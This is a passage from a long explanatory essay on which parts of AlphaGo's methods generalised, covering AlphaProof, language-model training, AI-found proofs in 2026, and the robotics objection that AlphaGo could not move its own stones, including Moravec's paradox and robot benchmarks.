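| MuZero, outside games | Compressing video and allocating memory on a chip | Dean |
| AlphaChip | Arranging the parts of a computer chip | Dean |
| AlphaTensor | Finding faster ways to multiply matrices | Dean |
| AlphaDev | Finding faster sorting and hashing routines | Dean |
| AlphaProof | Proving mathematical statements | Both |
| AlphaFold | Predicting the shapes of proteins | Hassabis |
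| AlphaEvolve | Improving computer programs | Hassabis |

### Small gains outside games

Some industrial problems resemble games. In video compression, the software has to decide how much data to use for each frame, and data used on early frames is not available for later ones. MuZero's approach improved these decisions by about 4% for YouTube, by Dean's figures, and gave a similar gain in allocating memory on a chip. Systems that DeepMind built for a single problem, such as AlphaChip and AlphaTensor, brought improvements of 5% to 30%.

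AlphaTensor looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The school method for two 2-by-2 matrices takes eight multiplications, but seven are enough. AlphaTensor treated each multiplication as a move in a game and tried to finish in as few moves as possible, since a method with fewer multiplications is faster.

A gain of 4% is worth a lot to a service as large as YouTube, even if it looks small next to beating Lee Sedol. But it is only modest evidence of generality, because engineers had to define a position, a move and a win for each problem and then train a system for it. The methods are still what Brundage called general approaches for building narrow systems. DeepMind also chose which problems to try and had less reason to publish its failures, so we can't judge from a list of successes how often the methods work.

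### The disputed heirs

A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. Biologists had spent 50 years trying to predict the shape from the chain when AlphaFold 2 did it in 2020. DeepMind has since published predicted structures for 200 million proteins, and Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024.

AlphaFold learned mainly from protein structures that laboratories had already measured. It did not play against itself or search through sequences of moves, so Dean has good grounds for leaving it out. Hassabis does connect it to AlphaGo, because both problems involve an enormous number of possibilities.

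Eric Jang, the roboticist who rebuilt AlphaGo, sees a more specific connection between AlphaGo and AlphaFold. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he first saw in AlphaGo how much simulation a small neural network could replace. Working out a protein's shape step by step would take a very long simulation, and examining a Go position takes a very deep search, but a network can approximate either result well in a few steps. If this is what AlphaFold took from AlphaGo, its success is evidence that neural networks in general can replace long computations, but little evidence about planning.

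It is harder to say whether AlphaEvolve descends from AlphaGo. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as an evolutionary system that keeps a population of programs. A language model produces altered versions of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the best go into the next round. Hassabis compares this to AlphaGo's search for a good move, and both systems use a network to suggest candidates and a computer to test them. However, AlphaEvolve has no equivalent of AlphaGo's value function, which estimates how an unfinished game will turn out. Its loop also improves the programs, whereas AlphaGo Zero's loop improved the network. Programmers were already evolving solutions in this way long before AlphaGo.

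### AlphaProof and the proof as a game

Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, explain how it works. (The team included Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul.)

The game takes place in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A position consists of what the prover may assume and what it still has to prove. A move is a short piece of code called a tactic. Lean enforces the rules by either rejecting the tactic or returning the new position.

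Suppose the task is to prove that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true.

1. The first tactic assumes that P and Q are true. The goal is now "Q and P".
2. The second splits this into two goals, Q and P.
3. Each goal follows from the assumption. Lean finds nothing left to prove, and the game is won.

AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score higher. The value function therefore estimates how many steps remain. When a goal splits into parts that need three and seven steps, AlphaProof counts seven steps remaining, the length of the longer part, rather than the total of ten. Hubert's team chose this rule to encourage the program to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

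A single network suggests tactics and estimates the steps remaining, and a tree search like AlphaGo's decides which suggestions to follow up. The search scores a move that leaves n steps as

Q = γ^(n − 1),

where γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a move with one step left would score 1 and a move with eleven left would score 0.35. The search also adds an exploration bonus, as AlphaGo's did.

The team had to make other changes to the search. A Go program can list every legal move, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so AlphaProof samples a few and draws more at positions the search keeps returning to. When a goal splits into parts, every part needs a proof, and the search prioritizes the part that looks hardest. AlphaProof has no opponent waiting for a reply, so it never has to commit to a move. It keeps extending one search tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

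#### How it practised

AlphaProof learned from existing text and proofs before learning from its own attempts, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Hubert and his colleagues first trained the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

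AlphaProof could not practise through self-play, because a proof has no opponent and each problem starts from a different position. The team used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, producing many versions of each and around 80 million statements in total. Many of the translations were wrong. On 50 typical Olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. But AlphaProof could still practise by trying to prove or disprove a wrong translation, because it was a precise statement.

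A scheduling program favoured problems that AlphaProof solved on some attempts and failed on others. This kept the practice at a useful level of difficulty, much as an evenly matched opponent does in self-play.

AlphaProof, AlphaGo's closest descendant, also learned from different data than AlphaGo Zero did. AlphaGo Zero's network learned from every position, including those in lost games, and this was part of why it learned so well. Hubert's team discarded AlphaProof's failed attempts and trained its network to repeat the steps of successful ones.

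#### The 2024 Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students. In 2024, experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including one that only five contestants had solved. It failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold.

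AlphaProof took two to three days to find each of its solutions, far longer than contestants get. It spent this time generating variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and training on them. In the Hubert team's tests on past Olympiad problems outside geometry, AlphaProof solved 33% with two minutes of computing per problem on one of Google's AI chips and 44% with twelve hours. When it also trained on variants, using 500 days of chip time per problem, it solved 58%.

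Besides the translation, AlphaProof had help finding answers. Several problems asked for an answer, such as all the functions with a certain property, as well as a proof. A general Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidate answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. The result is strong evidence that AlphaGo's kind of planning works in mathematics once people and other programs have put the problem into the form of a game.

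### How the general models learned

General-purpose models overtook this specialised system within a year. Storyboard18's *AI thinks like a mathematician! OpenAI model solves olympiad problems* (2025) reports that an experimental OpenAI language model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 Olympiad under the same conditions as the contestants. OpenAI had not built the model specifically for mathematics, and OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei presented the result as a milestone for general-purpose reinforcement learning. Gemini's Deep Think mode also reached the gold-medal standard that year. Hassabis attributes Gemini's result to "an approach inspired by AlphaGo" but does not say which parts of AlphaGo he means.

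Companies train language models in two main stages. In the first, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. Given "The sky is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "blue". AlphaGo's first network learned to predict Go moves in the same way. VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* quotes Chris Maddison, a member of the original AlphaGo team, as saying that language models differ from AlphaGo in some ways but that the core technology has not changed.

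The second stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes out an attempt, perhaps 100,000 tokens long. A program compares the final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code to see whether it passes a set of tests. Training makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely. Hubert and colleagues credit OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 with showing that this works on a large scale. Each tenfold increase in computation improved the models' results by roughly the same amount, whether the computation was used in training or in answering.

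The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed to a 2021 paper in which Andy Jones found that a board-game program could make up for less training by searching longer before each move. Patel thinks Jones essentially anticipated the later discovery that language models do better with more time to reason.

#### Credit for the right step

The second stage looks more like the self-play in the original 2016 AlphaGo than anything in AlphaGo Zero. After winning a game, the original program became a little more likely to play each move it had made in that game. Dean identifies this method as REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, which Jang also uses to explain how language models learn from success.

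Jang illustrates the weakness of this method with two equally strong Go programs that play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it happens to find a single better move. Rewarding the winners reinforces thousands of moves that made no difference along with the one that did. The method can still work, but it needs an enormous number of games to distinguish the useful moves from the rest. AlphaGo Zero's search largely avoided this problem.

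Language models usually learn without that kind of search. Jang gave several reasons why it has been hard to transfer:

- AlphaGo's selection rule depends on how often the search has visited each move. Language offers so many possible continuations that a search would probably never try the same thought twice.
- A Go program can stop in the middle of a game and estimate who is winning. It is much harder to tell whether half an argument is on the way to a solution.
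- The rule might favour thoughts that are obvious and correct but do not solve the problem.

Researchers at Google tried tree-shaped reasoning in 2023 or 2024, and Jang considers the approach still an open question. He thinks some form of looking ahead may return, and that it suits mathematics better than business negotiation. Models trained without tree search already do something similar in their written reasoning, where they may abandon an approach that fails and go back to try another.

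#### Why the models needed human text

Finding a first reward is even harder for language models than it was for the Atari programs, because an untrained model has almost no chance of stumbling on a proof.

Patel quantified the difficulty with the example of an untrained model that chooses at random among 100,000 tokens to complete "The sky is". If training shows the model the right word, it gains log₂(100,000), or about 17 bits of information. (The result of a fair coin toss gives one bit.) If training only marks its guess right or wrong, the model gains about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost certainly wrong. Once the model has a 50% chance of being right, both methods give it one bit.

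Training on human text gets the model past this unproductive early period. Because that text covers law, cookery and chemistry as well as mathematics, the model starts the second stage with some ability in nearly everything people write about.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

AI has solved hundreds of long-standing mathematical problems since September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times article *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*. Two of the results show how much combining human text with checkable problems has achieved.

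#### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

This hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the task is to set yes-or-no switches so that they meet every condition on a list. Each condition involves three switches. With 100 switches there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, and each extra switch doubles the number. There were faster methods than trying every setting, but the hypothesis was that even the best method would need time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle.

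An internal OpenAI model found an algorithm that avoids this growth. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* dates the discovery to 16 October and its verification in Lean to the next day. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, so whether P equals NP remains open. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* notes that researchers widely believed the hypothesis and had based hundreds of papers on it.

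The model therefore could not have got this result by repeating what experts thought. Move 37 was similar evidence that AlphaGo did more than repeat experts, but only in Go.

#### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, describes where a particular function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof that he had found with an internal version of Claude. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

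Lean checks that the steps of a proof lead to the stated theorem, but someone also has to check that the theorem is the right one. Members of the Lean community checked both within a day. *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis in Lean's mathematical library, and that separate programs then checked the proof.

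In the account he gave with the proof, described in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps. So Alpöge did some of the planning. Other results came with less guidance. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that the paper that proved Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, names an internal Claude model as its author.

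#### What is known about the method

Anthropic has described how an unreleased Claude model reached an earlier, partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked it to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on parts of the task. They ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner contributed little beyond encouragement. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens.

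In May, Anthropic staff had used a more orderly version of this to solve a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos reportedly solves OpenAI's landmark Erdős problem*, separate instances of the model worked out possible solutions, one instance summarised them, and further instances continued independently from the summary.

Both procedures are searches in the everyday sense, because the model explores many lines and drops those that fail, but neither is AlphaGo's tree search. AlphaGo's programmers wrote a formula for choosing which line to explore next, while Claude made most such choices by reasoning in words. Much less is public about how Anthropic trained the model, so nobody outside the company can say how much of its ability came from practice on proofs and how much from mathematical text.

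#### Inventing a game as deep as Go

Hassabis proposed a harder test of creativity than any of these. He wrote that a general AI should be able to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just find a new strategy for Go.

The 2026 proofs do not meet this test, because people had already posed all these problems. The ideas in them may not be entirely new either. OpenAI's models had proved a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October, and the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating told the Hindustan Times that that proof combined many things people had already toyed with. But the full proof in November first struck him as completely different.

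Hubert and colleagues describe a similar gap in their own system, AlphaProof, which solved problems using a fixed library of concepts, whereas research mathematicians also add new concepts and judge which ones are interesting. A computer could check that a new game has consistent rules and that skilled players beat weak ones, but it has no comparable way to check whether people would still want to study the game after 2,500 years.

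### Which part of the recipe generalised

The AlphaGo method that spread furthest is training a system on its own attempts when a computer can judge them. Tests check code and Lean checks proofs, much as the rules of Go determined whether AlphaGo had won. Spending more computation on hard decisions also carried over to general models, though they spend it mostly on written reasoning. AlphaProof and a few specialised systems still use explicit tree search, but general models mostly don't.

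This does not mean that AlphaGo caused the later progress. Dean points out that DeepMind built it from fairly standard components, and other researchers could have taken REINFORCE or neural networks from the same sources. Hassabis runs DeepMind, so it is unsurprising that he credits AlphaGo generously for later work. For a forecaster, AlphaGo's influence matters less than whether its success in Go was an early sign of what such methods could do elsewhere, and it was for mathematics and programming.

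It is harder to tell whether this was also a sign of progress on tasks that can't be judged automatically. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which no program can check the way Lean checks a proof.

Today's models got their breadth from human data, which AlphaGo Zero did not use. As discussed in the 2017 exchange, AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because knowledge of Go follows from the rules. The rules of Lean also determine which proofs are valid, but Hubert's team kept human proofs as a tenth of the examples in each batch until the end of AlphaProof's training. General models, which mostly deal with subjects that have no such rules, depend far more on human writing.

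## The objection that AlphaGo could not move the stones

Some roboticists thought that DeepMind had skipped the hard part of Go by having Aja Huang place AlphaGo's stones. The human writing that general models learn from contains very little about how to pick up a stone, because people learn this by handling things and rarely need to describe it.

The roboticist Siddhartha Srinivasa half-joked in 2016 that moving the pieces might be the hardest part of Go. In *Come on, Let's Give the Robots Hands Already*, Perlongo (2016) pointed roboticists to the Wired article that contained the remark. According to the article's subtitle, the difficulty arises because people designed the physical world for themselves.

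Manuela Veloso's demand that the machine move its own pieces was more ambitious than it sounds. She wants a robot that can recognise any set of pieces, move them on any board in any light, and "never let the piece fall except on the right square". Nautilus points out that IBM could have given Deep Blue a robot arm in 1997, but an arm that works on one known board under fixed lights would not satisfy her.

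Moving the stones is almost a closed task when there is one board, one lamp and a tray that always holds the next stone in the same place, because engineers can measure everything beforehand and have the arm repeat a few motions. Veloso's version of the task removes these fixed conditions.

### What it takes to place one stone

The robot first has to find a stone and tell what colour it is. This is harder than it seems, as Rodney Brooks, a roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner and several factory robots, explains in his 2018 essay *Steps Toward Super Intelligence III*. He shows a picture of a chequerboard in which a white square in shadow is the same shade of grey as a black square in the light. People see one as white and the other as black because their brains correct for the shadow. A robot that only measured brightness could confuse a white stone in shadow with a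 black stone in the light.

The robot also needs to know where things are to within a few millimetres. Many robots learn by copying movements that a person has guided them through. The engineer Benjie Holson, quoted in Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, estimates that these robots are accurate to about one to three centimetres. The lines on a Go board are a little over two centimetres apart, so an error of this size could put the stone on the wrong point.

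Next, the robot has to grip the stone. Go stones are smooth and shaped like lenses, and the usual robot hand is a pair of parallel fingers that slide together. If the fingers close near the rim, they press on sloping surfaces and tend to squeeze the stone out. Friction can prevent this only if

tan(slope) ≤ μ,

where μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how strongly two materials resist sliding. If μ is 0.3, the steepest slope that works is about 17 degrees. On anything steeper, squeezing harder only shoots the stone across the table.

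A good grip can still fail while the arm is moving. Human fingertips have receptors that pick up the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, so people can tighten their grip before they drop it. A camera does little to help a robot detect a slip because the robot's fingers hide most of the stone.

The robot then has to stop pushing as soon as the stone touches the board. If its estimate of the board's height is two millimetres too low, it presses the stone into the wood. If the estimate is too high, the stone drops and may knock its neighbours out of place. In a crowded position, the fingers also have to fit between stones that almost touch.

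Finally, the robot has to notice and correct its mistakes. In a typical game of 150 moves, each player places about 75 stones. A robot that places each stone correctly 99% of the time has a 47% chance of finishing the game without an error. If it also catches and corrects nine errors in ten, it has a 93% chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors. But different errors need different corrections. If the robot drops a stone on the floor, it has to pick it up, whereas if a stone pushes three others off their points, it has to put those back in place.

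AlphaGo had none of these difficulties. Every move it chose had the effect that the rules specified, because Huang took care of the rest.

### What the objection is supposed to prove

People use the missing arm to support at least three claims, and it is possible to accept one and reject the others.

**Manipulation is harder than Go.** This was the point of Srinivasa's joke, and many roboticists agree. In Discover's *Humans Beat Robots Hands Down*, Matt Mason of Carnegie Mellon University calls the difficulty of manipulation the "number one lesson" of robotics and says it contradicts everyday experience, since almost everyone is good at it. Marc Raibert, who founded Boston Dynamics and now works on these problems at the RAI Institute, told the institute that humanoid robots still had almost no dexterity.

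History supports the objection. In 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT advised by the computer chess pioneer Claude Shannon, had a computer-controlled arm picking up and stacking blocks. Machines have since beaten the best human players at chess and Go, but robots still cannot do what Veloso asked for.

The fact that manipulating objects is harder than playing Go doesn't show that general intelligence requires it. Predicting next year's share prices is also harder than Go, but nobody would refuse to call a machine intelligent because it couldn't do that. A better argument starts from what people expect general AI to achieve. In Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science*, Lee, whose company Medra builds robots that use ordinary laboratory equipment, argues that someone eventually has to do the experiments, however good the thinking is. So a machine that is supposed to do science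 must either handle the equipment itself or have a person or another machine do it. Whether it must handle objects itself to count as generally intelligent depends on the definition, and some definitions leave out physical tasks.

China's AI strategy rests on a slightly different idea, that a machine might need to practise on physical objects to become generally intelligent, even if it is never tested on physical skills afterwards. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that China has embraced robots, drones and other AI with a body as a critical pathway to general AI, whereas many American and European scientists and companies consider language models the most promising route.

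**Intelligence grows out of having a body.** Brooks is the best-known defender of this view. He argued in his 1990 essay *Elephants Don't Play Chess* that an intelligent system has to be grounded in the physical world through its own sensing and acting. He wanted researchers to start with simple robots that could cope with real surroundings and build up from there. Alan Turing considered something similar in 1948. He thought a sure way to make an intelligent machine would be to replace every part of a man with machinery and let it roam the countryside, but concluded that the technology of his day was inadequate.

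Language models are strong evidence against this view. Brooks concedes that they became fluent without the grounding in real experience that everyone had thought necessary. A defender of this view could reply that the models learned from text written by people with bodies, and so inherited the benefits of having a body. That may well be true, but then a machine can get those benefits without a body of its own.

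A more cautious version of the objection still stands. According to Nautilus, the approach called embodied cognition holds that nobody can understand the intelligence of a creature with a body without taking the physical world into account. This claim is about people, animals and robots, so a language model running in a data centre doesn't contradict it.

### Football as a rival milestone

The founders of RoboCup, a robot football competition whose goal is for robots to beat the human world champions by 2050, chose a game that lacks much of what makes Go convenient. Veloso points out that no two football matches are identical, because the ball rolls a little differently each time, whereas two games of Go could in theory be the same. In one RoboCup league, a central computer directs all of a team's robots, much as one player moves all the pieces on one side in chess. In another, each robot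 has to rely on its own sensors and has difficulty even identifying its teammates. Some robots use shirt colour to do this, and they occasionally get confused and play for the wrong side.

For a long time, balance was a bigger obstacle than tactics. One team had every player except the goalkeeper sent off for pushing, mostly because robots standing on one leg to kick fell into each other. The organisers also make the conditions harder every year, according to the 2016 Robohub article. In 2015 they replaced the green carpet with artificial turf and made the ball and goalposts white, so robots that had improved could look worse than the year before. Many benchmarks have the weakness that teams can prepare for one fixed set of conditions, and these changes make that harder. Under the organisers' timetable, eight robots are due to compete with an amateur human team by 2030, and eleven are due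 to face star players by 2040.

Football tests movement, vision and teamwork in an unpredictable setting far better than Go does, but it barely tests the use of hands. Only the goalkeeper handles the ball during play, so a robot could be an excellent striker and still not be able to pick up a Go stone. A robot team might also win mainly because it never tires and kicks harder than any human, much as Deep Blue relied on its computing speed.

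### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the best-known explanation of why champion board-game programs can't move the pieces. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox and usually state it more broadly, as the claim that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines, and the reverse.

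Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Animals have been sensing and moving for about a billion years, and those that did it badly died out, so people have inherited superb abilities that they use without noticing. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old. He concluded that it isn't especially difficult in itself and only seems so because people haven't had time to get good at it.

#### Narayanan's chart

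In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked for evidence for Moravec's paradox and found that nobody had ever tested it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he explains that researchers would have to measure how hard a sample of tasks is for people and for AI, then plot the results. He gives examples of tasks that are easy for both, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI.

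| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing noughts and crosses | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting share prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Narayanan argues that AI researchers pay attention to only two of these corners. Football interests them because people can play it, which proves that it can be done, and web search interests them because it is useful. Nobody writes papers about noughts and crosses, and few serious researchers work on problems that look hopeless.

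Ignoring the other two corners is enough to create the paradox. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each corner, so that difficulty for people is unrelated to difficulty for AI. If researchers discuss all the tasks in the two interesting corners but only ten from each of the others, 200 of the 220 tasks they discuss (91%) will fit the paradox.

Narayanan also rejects the evolutionary explanation. The 1970s programs that impressed Moravec could plan how to stack blocks, but they worked only in narrow settings with fixed rules. Reasoning about open-ended problems needs common sense, which is supposed to be hard for machines. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without all the abilities underlying it. He thinks AI got good at chess because it could practise with immediate, accurate feedback, which it can't get for legal arguments.

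#### Erdil's defence

A year earlier, Ege Erdil, then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, had defended a more careful version of the paradox in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024). The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and the human genome holds only a few hundred megabytes of information, far too little to specify them one by one. Erdil argues that evolution therefore can't have stored finished skills in the genome, but could instead improve the brain's layout and how the brain learns.

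Erdil expects evolution to have done best on abilities that are both very old and very valuable for survival, such as seeing and controlling the body. Communication is also old, but an animal gains little from being good at it if its companions are bad at it, and computers exchange information far faster than people do.

He also explains that the paradox is surprising because people judge a task's difficulty by how much better the best person is than an average one. One mathematician may get ten times as much done as another, but evolution has made almost everyone good at picking up things like stones, so nobody is impressed by it.

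This account makes predictions, unlike the popular version. In December 2024, Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research early, along with software engineering, some kinds of art and parts of senior management. He expected it to take longer to automate the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

#### Which of them is right

Narayanan is right that the broad version of the paradox is unproven. His criticism applies less to the claim that manipulation is harder than Go, because that claim compares two particular tasks and doesn't depend on how anyone chose the other tasks.

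So far, events have followed Erdil's order. By late 2026 AI was proving famous conjectures and writing a great deal of software, but it posed little threat to plumbers' jobs. Erdil named the tasks in advance, so he can't have chosen them to fit the results. But Narayanan's account predicts much the same, since a computer can check a proof or a program. When he wrote, he considered AI reasoning in scientific research very much unsolved. The proofs of the following autumn have made that partly out of date, though they came in a field with the kind of feedback he thought mattered.

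Novel writing and management would test the two explanations better. Both are recent skills at which some people are far better than others, so Erdil expects AI to master much of them fairly soon. Neither gives a machine automatic scores to learn from, so Narayanan should expect slower progress.

Some other cases fit the evolutionary explanation badly. Vision is very old, yet machines became much better at recognising objects around 2012, using ideas that researchers had largely worked out before Moravec published his book. Legs are much older than hands that can use tools, but today's robots dance better than they handle objects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the best model read analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Clocks are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone to read them, although reading them draws on older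 visual skills.

Erdil thinks that enough data can make up for worse learning algorithms. This would explain the breakthrough in vision, since the internet is full of pictures, but it has no comparable supply of data on how to use hands. Narayanan's warning applies here too, since anyone who feels safe from robots because of Moravec's paradox is making the same mistake as someone who felt safe from computer vision in 2010.

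### What robots could do in late 2026

AI100 is a long-running Stanford project that periodically reviews the field of AI. Its 2021 report revisited a list of challenges that the computer scientist Raj Reddy had set. AI had fully or largely met several, including a world-champion chess machine. Those still open included mathematical discovery and a small set of machine tools that could make more tools from local raw materials. AI has since made major mathematical discoveries. AI100 published a new report in November 2026, which Smith (2026) announced in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*. Robohub noted that the report lists embodied AI among the most inspiring grand challenges still open.

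The leading approach in robotics starts with a general AI model that can already interpret images and text. Researchers train it further, mostly on recordings of people operating robots by remote control, until it can turn an instruction such as "put the red ball in the blue bin" directly into arm and gripper movements. ChinaTalk's *Robots Still Suck*, a report from the main robot-learning conference in November 2026, describes real progress over the previous year, though only an expert would notice it. Robots that can do a wide range of jobs without special preparation were still a long way off.

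That week, Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.2 did better than many specialised models on RoboDojo, a benchmark for controlling two robot arms, with a success rate of 64.9%. OpenAI had also dissolved its robotics team, and its biggest advance in robotics came from its general model Astra.

#### The same jobs with and without a body

Robots' Last Exam, a benchmark from 28 November, tested nine models on 16 complete jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses, laboratories and offices. To make a drink, for example, a model must find the right items and work the equipment, and an early mistake can make every later step impossible.

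The models first controlled grippers that floated freely and a camera they could move anywhere. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* reports that Fable 5.2 completed five of the 16 jobs, Claude Opus 5.5 completed two and GPT-6.2 Astra one. When the models had to do the same jobs with a simulated two-armed robot that could reach and bend only as far as the real one, none of the nine completed any.

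Fable 5.2 did much better on short tasks with everything set up in advance, completing 46 of 80, or 58%. If its failures were independent, it would complete five such tasks in a row only about 6% of the time, so long jobs would be difficult even for a model that never lost track of what it was doing. But accumulated failures can't explain why the scores fell to zero when the grippers were attached to a body, because the jobs were the same length. The models could sometimes work out what had to happen to the objects, but not how to get a jointed arm to do it.

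#### Warehouses and homes

Robots are most reliable at tasks that vary least. *2026具身智能十大年度开发者成果发布* (北京青年报 [Beijing Youth Daily], 2026) lists two robots shown in November with 99.9% success rates: one that grasps objects on spoken instructions and one that picks goods in warehouses. A robot with that success rate would have a good chance of getting through a game of Go without a failure, if stones were no harder for it to handle than the objects it was built to pick up.

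Robots can still do badly in unfamiliar homes. *具身智能机器人沪上接受“大考”* (2026), from China's Science and Technology Daily, cites an industry report in which the same robot's success rate was up to 77 percentage points lower in real homes than in simulation. With a gap that large, a robot that succeeded 90% of the time in simulation would succeed only 13% of the time in a real home.

Competitions now try to reproduce some of this variety. The organisers of one in Shanghai shuffled the materials at random and sometimes made equipment break down. Another opened in Ma'anshan on 5 December with more than 100 teams, and Xinhua's *2026 Real-World Skills Challenge for Humanoid Robots and Embodied AI opens* (2026) has photographs of robots folding a towel, inserting a memory stick and playing table tennis. This range of tasks would have been astonishing twenty years ago, but the photographs don't show how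 many attempts each one took.

### Brooks's doubts about dexterity

In 2025 Brooks argued that the humanoid robots that companies were building would not learn to use their hands well, however much money investors spent. He predicted that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Brooks has a stake in this, because his company makes warehouse robots on wheels and has to persuade investors who prefer humanoids, but he gives reasons that anyone can check.

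Brooks's main reason is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He describes two videos from the laboratory of Roland Johansson, a Swedish researcher who has studied touch for decades. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long.

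Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoid robots mainly on videos of people doing chores. Brooks thinks such videos leave out most of what matters. He rejects the comparison with speech recognition, image recognition and language models, which also learned from huge collections of examples. In each case, he argues, engineers already knew how to capture the right information. Telephone companies, for example, had spent decades working out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has yet found a way to record touch, transmit it and play it back.

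This is a good argument that touch would help robots, but a weaker one that they need it. The woman with numb fingertips did light the match, using her eyes and the sense of force in her muscles. Brooks himself wrote in a 2018 essay that a person using a cheap plastic reach grabber, with two fingers and no sense of touch at the tips, is more dexterous than any robot hand in history. If he is right, much of what robots lack is in how the hand is controlled rather than in the hand itself.

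GESDA's *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, a survey of the field, expects better touch sensing to bring new tasks within reach but treats the shortage of data as a bigger barrier. Companies are trying to fix that shortage. Maniformer, a Chinese firm founded in February 2026, has collected more than a million hours of recordings and pays people about $12 for each usable hour of housework done with its grippers. If Brooks is right, more hours of recordings will help much less than expected unless they also capture what the hands feel. A supermarket employee at the Shanghai competition described the kind of problem Brooks has in mind, saying that many humanoids have trouble with cartons and drinks bottles that give when squeezed because their grippers have poor force feedback.

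Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong thing. Most learn a policy that maps sensor readings directly to the next movement. People seem to follow a plan of smaller tasks, such as straightening the matches before picking one up, and adjust it by touch. If so, a robot would have to learn both to make such plans and to adjust them by touch.

Some evidence suggests that planning is part of the difficulty. *Butter-Bench* (2025) tested language models on controlling a robot. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. The models struggled most with understanding people and with planning several steps through space, and extra training in reasoning about the physical world did not improve their scores.

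## The reply that planning is the core and manipulation is peripheral

The Butter-Bench results suggest that robots fail partly because they plan badly. Someone could conclude from this that planning is the main problem and manipulation is a minor one. Many forecasters work as though this were true, but no single author seems to have made the whole argument, so the version below is a reconstruction from several people's writing.

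1. People who cannot move are no less intelligent for it.
2. A machine that plans well can get people to carry out its plans, as AlphaGo did.
3. Most of the effects that forecasters care about, such as faster research and better software, need no hands.
4. So the failures of robots are weak evidence about how near general AI is.

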